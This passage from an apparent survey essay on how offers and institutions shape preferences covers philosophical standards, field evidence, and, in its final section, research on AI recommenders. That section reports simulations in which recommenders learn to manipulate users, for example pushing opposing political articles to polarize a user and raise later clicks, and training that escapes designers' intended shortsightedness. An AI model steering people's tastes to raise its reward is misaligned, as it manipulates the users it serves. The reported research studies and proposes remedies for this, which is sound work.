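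Elster sympathizes with this theory but has doubts about the second step. Psychologists would explain that step by people's tendency to bring their beliefs into line with what they hear themselves say, and he points out that preferences formed this way are not autonomous. The Swedish participants in the last section, who moved toward opinions they had never held after explaining them aloud, illustrate the worry. A debater can also stay selfish without being insincere. Several policies may serve the common good while each gives an extra benefit to a different group, and each group will find it easy to believe an economic theory under which only the policy that favors it works. Elster's example is the economics of the early Reagan administration.

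He also fears conformity. If everyone at a meeting agrees, some may have changed their minds only because they saw which way the majority was going, so he would have more confidence in a decision that a minority had voted against. The people who turn up to long discussions also tend to be privileged. And discussions have to end at some point, usually without unanimity, so the participants will still need to vote. Discussion can therefore supplement the adding up of preferences but can't replace it.

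Elster left Schumpeter out of his comparison because politicians who manufacture preferences blur the line between adding up people's wants and changing those wants by rational discussion. But real forums contain such politicians, as Elster recognizes when he calls for careful design of institutions. Asking participants whether they are glad to have changed their minds cannot settle whether a meeting succeeded either, since they will answer with the preferences the meeting gave them.

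### Bus or bicycle?

The employee in the first section initially rates the bus (A) 6 and the bicycle (B) 5. After a year of A, she rates them 9 and 3; after a year of B, she rates them 4 and 8. Philosophers and economists have proposed several standards that her employer could use to choose between A and B.

| Standard | Result |
|---|---|
| Her earlier preferences | A |
| Her later preferences | whichever she received |
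| A weighted average of the two | A, but B on another scale that fits her choices equally well |
| Only what all her preferences agree on | no verdict |
| Her higher-order preferences | depends on which sort of commuter she would like to be |
| Preferences formed by a fair process | no verdict, if both offers are equally fair |
| Opportunity | no verdict between A and B, but a free choice is better than either |

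If her earlier preferences decide the matter, the employer can't win her approval by changing what she wants. But earlier offers helped shape those preferences too, and her earlier self may be a poor judge of what she will enjoy later. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives the example of a man whose pension scheme invites him to pay £50 now for a trip to a high-speed theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety, and it would be odd to buy it just because he wants it now.

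Her later preferences seem better in this respect, since she will have experienced the option and will have to live with it, but she will approve of whichever option she gets. Pettigrew gives a case in which it would be a bad mistake to choose an option because one will be glad of it afterward. A woman with a virus can conceive now or wait three months until it has cleared. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. She knows that she would love that child and, looking back, would not exchange it for the healthy one she could have had, but she should plainly still wait.

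Pettigrew thinks she is comparing the wrong things. Someone who reasons like this about the bus compares a bus lover's 9 for the bus with the same bus lover's 3 for the bicycle. She should compare the 9 with the 8 she would give the bicycle if she had become a cyclist. To make that comparison, the employer has to assume that her two future selves use the same scale.

### Averaging over selves

Pettigrew accepts the need for a common scale. He treats a person as something like a corporation, made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self as its chief executive. The present self should choose the option that would get the highest weighted average rating from all the selves, taking into account how likely each outcome is. A self gets more weight if it has much in common with the present one, such as memories or values, or if it made sacrifices that benefit the present self.

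With equal weights on the employee's present self and the self she would become, the bus scores (6 + 9)/2 = 7.5 and the bicycle scores (5 + 8)/2 = 6.5. The bus stays one point ahead under any weights that are the same for both options. But if we add two points to both of the cyclist's ratings, which changes none of her choices, the options tie at 7.5. If the future self then gets more than half the weight, the bicycle wins.

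Pettigrew devotes a chapter to ways of putting different selves on one scale. Under one of them, each self's best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. The bus then averages 1 and the bicycle ½, because each future self gives a 1 to the commute it has. The employee's slight initial preference for the bus therefore decides the choice. The rule reaches this verdict by ignoring how much she would enjoy either commute, which was the main reason to consult her future selves.

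*A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar average to explain how people actually behave. People choose worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences. When someone considers a new way of life, she gives her current worldview a weight of λ (lambda) and the one she would adopt the rest. A lower λ represents a more flexible mind.

Suppose the employee has become a cyclist but could talk herself into loving buses. If she stays as she is, she rates her commute at 8. If she switches, the bus is worth 4λ + 9(1 − λ), or 9 − 5λ, which exceeds 8 only if λ is below 0.2, so only a very flexible cyclist would switch. A bus lover would never switch to cycling, because the bicycle would be worth at most 8 to her and she already rates the bus at 9.

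Bernheim and colleagues prove that people who expect to keep whichever worldview they choose next can't cycle between worldviews. Each switch must raise the rating a person gives her way of life under the worldview that suits it best, as from 8 to 9 here, so with a finite number of options the switching must end. The proof rules out the endless exchanges of Hans in Luck, at least for tastes that people choose. But it relies on comparing ratings across worldviews, so it doesn't help an economist who doubts that such comparisons mean anything.

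### Where all her choices agree

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), Bernheim and Rangel avoid such comparisons by using only choices. They call one option better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. By this standard, anything she would choose from a menu, under any of the conditions the economist counts, is among the best options on that menu. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other standard with this property makes finer distinctions.

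This standard also cannot rank options in a circle. Suppose a person always chose A over B, B over C and C over A. If she were offered all three, then whichever she picked, she would be passing up an option she supposedly always chooses over it. The first section described a person who moves happily from A to B to C and back to A. By this standard, none of her moves is an improvement, because for each one there is some experience after which she would prefer the option she left.

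The employee would choose the bus at the start and after a year of buses, but the bicycle after a year of cycling, so the standard doesn't rank them. It can still rule out some options. If she rates a skateboard at 2 whatever she has been doing, the employer should not give her one. But the more an offer changes what people want, the less consistent their choices will be, so the standard tends to give no answer where one is most needed.

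Economists can draw more conclusions from people's choices by deciding that some choices don't count. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a person who chooses one thing in advance and another at the time. Some people would trust the earlier choice because it is free from temptation, and others would trust the later one because the person then fully appreciates what she is getting. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that the pattern of choices alone can't show which one should count, and they want anyone who discards a choice to say so and give reasons.

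The economist also has to decide how to define the options. Bernheim and Rangel would treat hunger as a circumstance that affects how good an option is for a person, rather than as a quirk of how she chooses. If a year of cycling is like hunger, then a bicycle for a practiced cyclist and a bicycle for a beginner are different goods, and her later choice doesn't contradict her earlier one. Her employer would have to ask her at the start which path she wants over the whole period, and her answer would be another earlier preference.

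Even when a person's later selves would all prefer the same option, it can be the wrong choice. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a reader is indifferent between a novel about two friends and a novel about a large group. Whichever she reads, she will end up wishing she had read the one about the group. But the novel about two friends will put her in a good mood, and the other will depress her. Suppose she would rate them 8 and 9 after reading the first, but 1 and 2 after reading the second. She never prefers the novel about two friends, but if she reads it, she will have read a book she rates 8, rather than one she rates 2. If the two scales are at all comparable, she should read the novel about two friends.

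Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, argue that choosing can itself make people feel guilty, proud or anxious, which is a further difficulty for any standard based on choice. Someone might choose the bicycle because she would feel guilty about choosing the bus, but be happier with the bus if a lottery gave it to her. They found that methods based on choice alone mismeasured welfare in a laboratory experiment on sharing money and in surveys about important economic decisions. Happiness and satisfaction ratings were not enough either, so the paper combines the two kinds of evidence.

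### The person she wants to be

Where choices conflict, *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* proposes adding evidence about higher-order preferences. The employer could ask the employee which sort of commuter she would like to become. If she has always wished she were someone who cycles, this seems a good reason to give her a bicycle, even though she now slightly prefers the bus. Because the reason is her own, acting on it is also less paternalistic than acting on her employer's views about exercise.

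Pettigrew objects that higher-order preferences may change together with the others, so that a year of buses also makes her glad to be a bus person and a year of cycling makes her glad to be a cyclist. The employer could then ask which of these attitudes she would prefer to have, but that preference may change too, and few people have any preferences at that level. Pettigrew also sees no reason why the higher-order preference should take priority. Someone who prefers spy stories but would like to prefer Virginia Woolf can resolve the conflict by changing her taste in books or by giving up her snobbery. In Friedman's example of the dishes, the lower-order preference seems the healthier one.

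This standard therefore gives an answer for some employees but not for others. It works best for someone who would still want to be a cyclist after a year on the bus, which the employer could check by asking people who have already ridden it for a year.

### How the preference arose

Elster objected to how the fox came to dislike grapes, which suggests counting only preferences that arose in an acceptable way. Unlike Galbraith's test, this standard doesn't condemn a love of Jane Austen merely because her novels came before it. Von Weizsäcker's ban on monopolies of influence is one version of the standard. Another, based on Colburn's account, would exclude preferences formed through covert influence.

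By either standard, the employer's lottery is fair if he runs it openly and supporters of buses and bicycles are free to make their case. The bus lovers' approval and the cyclists' approval are then equally respectable, so the employer still doesn't know what to give her. An unfair process would not help much. If he had secretly paid her colleagues to praise the bus, her approval of the bus would no longer count, and she would get a bicycle because of his misconduct over the bus, since only the cyclist's approval of the bicycle would remain.

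Elster's own list of bad influences is stricter, and includes adapting to what is possible, to what other people do and to what one has done before. This excludes both the bus lover and the cyclist, and probably most people's opinions and habits. He admits that he can't define an autonomous preference positively, and calls his first attempt, that no irrelevant causes have shaped it, "a singularly unhelpful explanation". A fair process may be better at identifying approval that a court or government should ignore than at choosing between two options that people approve of equally.

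### More to choose from

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), the British economist Robert Sugden argues that it is in each person's interest to have more opportunities, whatever she turns out to want. He proposes to stop asking what satisfies people's preferences. He sees each person as a responsible agent who treats her past, present and future actions as her own, even when they are inconsistent. On this view, a woman who takes the bus this year and cycles the next does not have to explain whether her earlier or later self was right.

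In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* (2021), Sugden defends his claim that most economists who study people's mistakes imagine a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each person, though psychology provides no evidence that such an agent exists. He also maintains that opportunity comes before welfare and its components, such as health. *Taking psychology seriously* calls his proposal a step in the right direction but says it takes too little from psychology. The paper draws on self-determination theory, which studies when people experience their actions as their own.

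The opportunity criterion clearly ranks two menus only when one contains everything on the other. It gives no clear ranking between a menu with only the bus and one with only the bicycle. Crettez (2023) addresses this problem in *On Sugden's normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets*, and Sugden has extended his criterion to compare whole economic systems. Most real policies give people some options and take others away, so the criterion's usefulness depends heavily on whether such extensions can avoid relying on preferences again.

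Here, at least, the employer can avoid the problem by letting everyone choose between the bus and the bicycle every year. But if he introduces this rule after the first year of the lottery, and everyone's tastes have changed as hers would, the lottery will still determine how each of them travels to work. The bus riders, who rate the bus at 9 and the bicycle at 3, will keep the bus, and the cyclists will keep their bicycles, even though everyone is free to switch.

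## 1998 to today: evidence that markets, rules and past supply shape tastes

The employee who comes to love whichever commute she receives is a made-up example. How much offers change what real people want is an empirical question. In 1998, Bowles reviewed what economists, psychologists and anthropologists knew about how markets and other economic institutions influence preferences.

Bowles defines preferences broadly, to include never telling lies as well as liking ice cream. He thinks people acquire most of them like an accent, from those around them and often without trying. This gives some support to Hayek, who had told Galbraith that consumers learn more from one another than from any salesman. Bowles cites 1950s research in which personal contact did considerably more than advertising to make people change brands of food and soap.

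### Five ways that institutions might change people

Framing is the quickest of the five effects that Bowles describes. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues (1994) had one person propose how to divide $10 with another. Proposers offered less when they had earned their role in a quiz and the instructions called the division an exchange. Bowles thinks people are already capable of both selfish and generous responses, and that a market-like setting brings out the selfish ones rather than making people more selfish.

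Rewards can also weaken a motive that people already have. William Upton studied 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver, and offered money to some of them. Frequent past donors who were offered money were much less likely to give blood than those who weren't. Among less committed donors, money made no clear difference.

Institutions also affect which traits benefit the people who have them. In a village where the same people trade for years, an honest person gains a reputation that brings her business. She gains very little from honesty when she trades with strangers she will never meet again, so fewer people may learn it or teach it to their children.

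Jobs seem to shape how people behave outside work. Robert Karasek followed Swedish workers from 1968 to 1974, when employers were redesigning many jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics. How a society makes its living also seems to influence how parents raise children. Anthropologists who compared 79 mostly non-literate societies could predict fairly well from the economy alone whether parents trained their children to comply or to assert themselves.

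Bowles admits that few of these effects rest on evidence that "will convince a confirmed skeptic". Researchers knew little about who picks up which trait from whom and didn't know how long a trait lasts after a person leaves the setting that produced it.

*Endogenous Social Preferences* (Carpenter 2005) also explained a flaw in some of the evidence. In many bargaining games, the other side can reject an offer, leaving both with nothing. A player who cares about other people as much as before may therefore offer less in a market-like game because she expects the other side to accept less. Carpenter measured his participants' generosity before and after such games, using choices that nobody could reject or repay. Because the tests before and after were different, he also gave both to 36 people who played no game in between. He concluded that anonymity and competition had each made people less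 generous. But he did both tests in the same session, so the effect may have faded by the next day.

Any effect of competition on moral behavior is probably small. Christoph Huber and colleagues (2023) ran 45 experiments, each designed by a different research team, to test whether competition makes people behave less morally. Across more than 18,000 participants, competition reduced moral behavior by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

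Markets may also affect people's attitudes to risk. *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* (2002) presents a model in which the risks people face shape these attitudes, along with evidence that risk aversion responds to market arrangements.

### Rules that change the people they govern

A rule that suits people's present preferences may fail if it changes them. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer (1995) found a small example of this in the laboratory. Groups of five decided how much money to put into a shared fund that benefited everyone, though each player gained by letting the others pay. In some groups, the experimenters used a rule that an economist would recommend. They shuffled the payoffs among the players at random, so that a selfish player did best by contributing everything. After eight rounds, all groups played seven more under the ordinary rules. Among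 the groups that could talk before each round, those that had played with shuffled payoffs now contributed less than those that had not, and their members said fairness had guided them less.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's explanation is that players who could rely on self-interest got no practice in thinking about fairness. The players may also have formed different expectations about one another, which would be a change in belief. Either way, an adviser who judged the rule only while it was in force would have missed harm that appeared after it ended.

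In his later book *The Moral Economy*, Bowles compared this problem to one Robert Lucas raised in 1976. Lucas argued that a model estimated under one economic policy will mislead a government that adopts another, because people will revise their expectations. Bowles made the same point about preferences. Kranton (2017), in *The Devil is in the Details*, thinks every graduate student in economics should read those pages, but she complains that the book gives policymakers little guidance. Most of the experiments show that an incentive made things worse, but not why.

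### Seeing, choosing and pricing

Psychologists have simpler evidence that experience can make people like something. In 1968 Robert Zajonc showed students invented words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of strangers, some once or twice and others up to 25 times. The students generally gave better ratings to whatever they had seen more often.

They had learned nothing about the words or the men that would justify this. In a later experiment with William Kunst-Wilson, Zajonc flashed irregular shapes too briefly for people to recognize them. When people then saw an old shape beside a new one, they identified the old one only 48 percent of the time, no better than chance, but preferred it 60 percent of the time. A changed belief can hardly explain this, so it is good evidence of a change in liking itself. Robert Bornstein reviewed 208 experiments in 1989 and found that the effect tended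 to be stronger when some time passed before the ratings.

More exposure isn't always better, however. In 2017 Matthew Montoya and colleagues combined 268 estimates of how liking changes with repetition, and found that it typically rises at first and then falls. Zajonc's students also had no earlier opinion of the words or faces, so his results don't show that repetition can displace a preference someone already has. (Experiments since 2023 have tested exposure that recommendation algorithms control.)

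Choosing something may also make people like it more. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household goods such as a toaster and a desk lamp, let them choose between two of the goods, and then had them rate everything again. They usually rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. For half a century psychologists took this as evidence that people talk themselves into liking what they have chosen.

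In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that people's ratings of an item they chose could rise, and their ratings of one they rejected could fall, even if their tastes stayed the same. Suppose a woman really likes a toaster at 6 and a lamp at 5, but her first ratings are slightly off and she gives both 5.5. She chooses the toaster because she likes it more. Her next ratings will on average be closer to 6 and 5, so the toaster appears to gain half a point and the lamp to lose half a point, though her choice only revealed her preference. Chen and Risen found such a shift even when people chose after rating the items twice, so the choice could not have caused it.

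To address the objection that choices may reveal existing tastes rather than change them, Tali Sharot and colleagues told participants that the names of two vacation destinations would flash by too quickly to read consciously, and asked them to pick one. No names appeared, so the choice could not reflect participants' tastes. Participants then learned which destination they had supposedly chosen, and rated it higher than before. Their ratings did not rise when a computer had made the choice. In another study, Sharot and colleagues asked people to choose between destinations themselves and found that the resulting change in preference was still there two and a half to three years later.

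Hadar Enisman and colleagues combined 43 studies that avoid the problem Chen and Risen identified, and in 2021 reported an average effect of 0.4 standard deviations. These studies support Brehm's conclusion, although his own experiment did not prove it. Participants' tastes seem to have changed, since they learned nothing new about the places. But most of these choices were between options people liked about equally, and a small influence can reverse such a ranking.

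The evidence on prices has held up less well. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) asked business students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would pay that much for each of several products, then stated the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the 20% of students with the lowest numbers offered about $16 on average, and the 20% with the highest numbers offered about $56.

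Yet almost all participants offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a rare wine than for an ordinary one. They knew which goods they preferred but had little idea how much money any of the goods was worth to them. If an arbitrary number can change valuations this much, that is also a problem for surveys in which economists ask duck hunters what a marsh is worth to them.

Others have found much weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found that arbitrary numbers had little or no effect on what people would pay for ordinary goods. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated one of the original team's experiments, in which people said how much they wanted to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. The effect was about half as large and could have been due to chance. In the original experiments, the first number still influenced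 people after several more rounds, but those rounds took place in a single session. A person who is unsure what a keyboard costs may also treat any number as a hint, which would change her belief about prices rather than her taste for keyboards.

### A fine for late parents

The best-known field experiment on rules took place in 1998 at ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with the children when parents came late. Gneezy and Rustichini counted late pickups for four weeks (*A Fine is a Price*, 2000). Then six randomly chosen centers announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents came ten or more minutes late. These centers withdrew the fine twelve weeks later. The table shows average weekly late pickups per center, calculated from the published counts.

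| | Six centers with the fine | Four centers without |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First four weeks of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Last four weeks of the fine | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| Four weeks after it ended | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended (last row), even though parents then faced the same official rules as at the start.

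Gneezy and Rustichini give one explanation in which parents' wants never change. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents had to guess what would happen if they were late too often. Suppose an extra half hour is worth 15 shekels to a mother. She thinks that if she is regularly late, each time carries a 1 percent chance of losing her child's place, which she would pay 5,000 shekels to keep. That is an expected loss of 50 shekels, so she comes on time. She then concludes from the fine that the manager is mild and that 10 shekels is the worst she will face. She now gains 5 shekels by being late. When the fine ends, she gains 15, since she still has no reason to fear a harsher penalty.

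Their other explanation is that a social norm changed. At first parents saw the teacher who stayed late as a generous person whose patience they shouldn't abuse. The fine turned her help into a service with a price, and parents felt free to buy as much of it as they liked. To explain why parents kept coming late after the fine ended, Gneezy and Rustichini need a further norm: "Once a commodity, always a commodity." The shift would count as a change of preference if parents with the same information now ranked a late pickup higher than before.

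Gneezy and Rustichini say their data cannot rule out either explanation. The bus and bicycle test in the first section required everyone to have the same information at the end, but here some parents had information from the fine that others lacked. Gneezy and Rustichini also observed the lasting effect for only four weeks.

The opposite happened in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that began fining late parents at its 32 children's centers in January 2013. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents beforehand and explained the trouble that lateness caused the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and a center could exclude a child as a last resort.

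The threat of exclusion matters if the Haifa parents were reacting to information about the penalties for lateness, because parents in Asnières had no reason to think a fine was the worst that could happen. The consultation and explanation matter if lateness depended on a social norm. Deschamps and Pénin cannot tell which feature worked, because the town introduced them all at once and the study had no comparable centers without fines. Lateness was also much rarer in Asnières to begin with, at about 0.6 percent of pickups, compared with nearly 5 percent in the Haifa centers that later introduced the fine.

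*Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, turned the Haifa study into a survey in which people recruited online imagined being the parents. The fine reduced how often they expected to be late, and their moral view of lateness did not shift in the way the norm explanation predicts. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the Haifa parents took several weeks to reach their new level of lateness, apparently by watching what happened when they came late, and people reading a short description can't do that.

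Other incentives have had equally mixed results. Kranton recounts an experiment in which Colombian villagers decided how much wood to take from an imaginary forest. Fines reduced their harvest at first, but it later rose well above its level before the fines. By contrast, a small tax on plastic bags in Ireland in 2002 cut their use by 94 percent within weeks. Sethi, in *Sam Bowles on Endogenous Preferences*, notes that modest payments raised COVID-19 vaccination in Sweden, whereas incentives in an American trial had negative effects on people hesitant about the vaccine. The payment may have suggested to them that the vaccine was risky. That would again be a change of belief, and a better explanation might have prevented it.

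### Brands and diets that move with people

Researchers can study much longer periods by looking at migrants. Two people who shop in the same store face the same prices, products and advertisements, so if one of them grew up elsewhere and buys differently, her past may be the reason.

*The evolution of brand preferences*, by Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow (2012), combines the grocery purchases of about 38,000 American households with a survey of where people had lived. When someone moves to a state where different brands lead, about 60 percent of the gap between her purchases and those of her new neighbors closes at once. The rest closes very slowly, and half of it remains after twenty years.

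Suppose a shopper moves from a state where a coffee brand has 60 percent of the market to one where it has 30 percent. Just after the move, the brand accounts for about 42 percent of her coffee purchases, and twenty years later for at least 36 percent. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow could still detect the influence of places that people had left fifty years earlier. They estimate that brand preferences explain 40 percent of the variation in market shares between regions.

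These households show that past supply can affect real purchases for decades, whereas the diner who acquired a lasting habit after a week of free meals was only an example in a model. The effect can protect a company that reached a region first long after its rivals offer equally good products. It fades slowly, so it resembles a very long-lasting version of the habit that wears off.

It is less clear that the movers' tastes differ from their neighbors'. Some may never have tried the local brand seriously, and would like it if they did. Others may wrongly believe that their old brand is better. In 2015 the same three economists and Jesse Shapiro found that ordinary Americans chose national brands of headache remedies over identical store brands 26 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for pharmacists. Knowing the ingredients seems to remove much of the attachment in that case. This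 knowledge should matter less for coffee or ketchup, because buyers can taste the difference and may have grown up with one of the flavors.

Food habits can persist even when they leave people hungry. In *The Caloric Costs of Culture*, Atkin (2016) studied people who had moved between Indian states, using surveys from 1983 and 1987–88 that recorded what 125,000 households bought in 169 categories of food. About 6 percent of the households were migrants. They got fewer calories per rupee spent on food than their neighbors did, because they kept buying the foods of their home state even when these were relatively expensive in their new one. The calorie shortfall was worst for people who moved between the wheat-eating north and the rice-eating south.

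The most affected migrants would have consumed about 7 percent more calories if they had shared their neighbors' tastes. Poor households adapted more, but their loss was still 5.3 percent, according to MIT News' *Counting calories*. Many of these families were close to malnutrition, so the calories they gave up for familiar food mattered a great deal.

The migrants could see what their neighbors ate and what it cost, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Another possibility is that they lacked the skill to cook the local staple, in which case the difference would lie in effort, as with the gym visits in the first section. If that were the main obstacle, we would expect the wife's origin to matter more, since women did most of the cooking, but households adapted less when the husband was the migrant. Atkin's explanation is that a husband from a rice-eating region simply demands rice. This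 is probably the clearest field evidence here of a difference in taste, though it may also reflect which spouse decided what the household ate.

An early version of Atkin's *Trade, Tastes and Nutrition in India* reported that the calorie gap disappeared only two generations after migration. The study also shows how regional tastes can reduce the short-run gains from trade. A food that grows well in a region is cheap there, so parents feed it to their children, who come to prefer it. If the government then removes trade barriers between regions, merchants will sell the food where it is scarce and its price at home will rise. People in every region can now buy other foods more cheaply, but the one they like best costs more. Economists who assume that everyone has the same tastes will therefore overestimate how much better people eat in the short run (Atkin 2012). The gains should increase as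 children grow up with the new prices, so an evaluation after five years could be less favorable than one after fifty.

### Two German states

Germany's division after the Second World War seemed to offer an even larger experiment, because one people lived under two economic systems for about forty years. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state or private initiative should provide for the sick, the old and the unemployed. Those who had lived in the communist East were considerably more likely to say the state, even after allowing for differences in income and other circumstances that might give them more to gain from state support. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest.

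East Germans were also more likely to believe that social conditions determine how well a person does in life. An East German who thinks the unemployed have had bad luck may want the state to help them for the same reasons as a West German who shares that belief. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln think this difference in beliefs explains part of the difference in support for state help, so communism seems to have changed both people's beliefs and what they thought a state should do.

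Comparing East and West Germans does not fully isolate the effect of communism. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann (2020) showed that the regions already differed in many ways before the war. About a fifth of the East's population then left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left were not a random selection. If people who disliked state control were more likely to leave, those who stayed would have favored the state more even if communism had changed nobody's mind. This could also explain part of the larger gap among older people, because only they had been old enough to decide to leave.

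Departures from East Germany before 1961 cannot so easily explain why former East Germans' answers moved toward West Germans' between 1997 and 2002. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated from this shift that the two groups would take one to two generations to agree. That is a long projection from five years of data, but it is similar to the time Indian migrants' families took to adopt the local diet. Change may take generations partly because some people never change their preferences, while their children grow up under different conditions.

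## 2019 to 2024: why AI systems gain by changing the preferences they serve

The day-care centers in Haifa set one fine for everybody, and parents took weeks to settle into new habits. A recommender system, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products a person sees, makes each user a separate offer and uses the response to choose the next one. If offers change tastes, such software can learn to change them in ways that improve its results, even if none of its developers had thought of doing so.

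Developers usually start from records of behavior. A video site, for example, might count a click as 1 and an ignored video as 0. A learning program uses millions of past offers to adjust its internal numbers until it predicts well who will click on what. The site then shows each user the videos with the highest predictions. Chatbot developers similarly ask people which of two replies is better, train one model to predict these judgments, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that this model scores highly.

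A system's reward function is the score that developers train it to maximize. It corresponds to the ranking R in the textbook model, and developers have mostly made the textbook assumption that it stays the same whatever the system does.

A site can also aim for the most clicks over a month instead of the next click. It would then use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training makes it more likely to repeat those that lead to a higher total reward. The total includes rewards that arrive much later, so training can favor an offer that gets no click today if it makes people more likely to click on tomorrow's offers.

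### Satisfying people or making them easier to satisfy

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that a system rewarded for satisfying users can earn more by learning what they like or by turning them into people who are easier to satisfy. Some tastes are easier to satisfy because more content exists for them, or because people who hold them strongly click more often than people who are lukewarm. The reward is the same either way, so training doesn't favor learning users' tastes over changing them.

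Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, made the same point about a program that developers judge only by how accurately it predicts clicks. The program can raise its score by improving its predictions or by making its users more predictable. The obvious precaution is to reward it only for the next step, so that it has no reason to change users for the sake of later rewards. Krueger and colleagues tested how reliable this is with a simple game in which a program either cooperates or defects at every step. Defecting adds 0.5 to its present reward and subtracts 1 from its next reward. A program that maximizes only its present reward should therefore defect every time, although cooperating would earn it more in the long run.

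Ordinary training produced defectors, as intended. The researchers then trained many copies at once and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, a common way to speed up training, and many programs learned to cooperate. Q-learning, another standard method, led to cooperation in three of five runs without this copying, even though the researchers had set it to ignore the future. So a system can learn not to be shortsighted even when its developers intend it to be.

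Krueger and colleagues found that, on a simulated news site, the copying method made predictions accurate sooner and changed users' interests more than another training method with the same goal. Some change was inevitable because they had built the site so that reading about a topic always increased interest in it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that planned ahead. It showed each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user at first clicked on 40 percent of the left-wing articles and 10 percent of the others. Right-wing articles made this user more partisan, which could raise the chance of a click on a left-wing article to 75 percent.

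The recommender had data on users' clicks but not their opinions. It learned to use roughly the first quarter of the session to infer which side a user was on. During much of the second quarter it showed him articles from the other side, which he seldom clicked on, and then it went back to his own side's articles. It followed this strategy with every simulated user except the centrist. Suppose that eight opposing articles were enough to raise a left-wing user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article from 40 to 75 percent. The recommender would lose 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 clicks while showing them, then gain 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 extra clicks from fifteen left-wing articles afterward.

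Kasirzadeh and Evans based the polarizing effect on studies of social media but describe their version as greatly simplified. Their simulation is good evidence that a standard learning method will find and use such an effect if it exists, but it provides little evidence of how large the effect is in real people.

They also considered a remedy in which developers model each user's tastes and reward the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts, whatever the user actually does. The recommender would then gain nothing by changing her tastes. But if she became interested in politics on her own, it would keep showing her as little politics as before.

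Farquhar and colleagues proposed a more selective version in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). A recommendation can affect later clicks directly or by changing the user's tastes. Their training objective counts only effects that occur through permitted causal paths. To exclude effects that occur through changed tastes, it uses the tastes the user would have had if the system had taken some default action. This removes the reward for changing tastes, but the system may still change them by accident. Krueger and colleagues had argued that removing such a reward is often better than rewarding a system for keeping tastes as they are, because people should remain free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

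### Three scores for the same recommendations

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell (2022), tried to estimate how a recommender would change users' preferences before a company put it into use. They trained a model on 7,500 histories of what simulated users had seen and chosen. The model predicted how the users' tastes would change almost as well as a method given the true rules behind those changes. The simulation was based on the theory of chosen preferences described earlier, in which people drift toward tastes they expect to bring them more satisfaction.

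The researchers then scored the same recommendations against the tastes users had at the time, the tastes they had started with, and the tastes they would have developed if the site had shown them items at random.

| Tastes used for scoring | Trained for the next step | Trained for the long run | Trained for the long run on all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
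| At the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for the long run did best when judged by the tastes users had at the time, because it had shifted those tastes in ways that made users' choices more predictable. But its recommendations had no value when judged by the tastes users started with. The bus and bicycle example in the first section raises the same problem, with an employer instead of software.

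The last column shows that training on all three scores largely prevents this. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting loss of engagement slight, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30 percent, which is a lot for a company that depends on engagement. They also chose a setting in which a long-run recommender could gain by changing its users' preferences, and they note that not all real settings are like this.

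### A model in which one event has several scores

Two years later a team that again included Carroll, Dragan and Russell asked what an AI system should maximize when preferences change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from the standard model of reinforcement learning. At step t the world is in some state sₜ, the system takes an action aₜ, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed function R gives the step a score. They add the person's own state, θₜ (theta), which contains everything in her that affects how she evaluates things. The system's action can now change both:

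T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) = the probability that the world moves to sₜ₊₁ and the person to θₜ₊₁

The model has a separate function R_θ for each state θ from which the person might evaluate a step, instead of a single function R. The step's score is R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where θ can be her state at that moment, her state ten years earlier, or a state she could have reached but never did.

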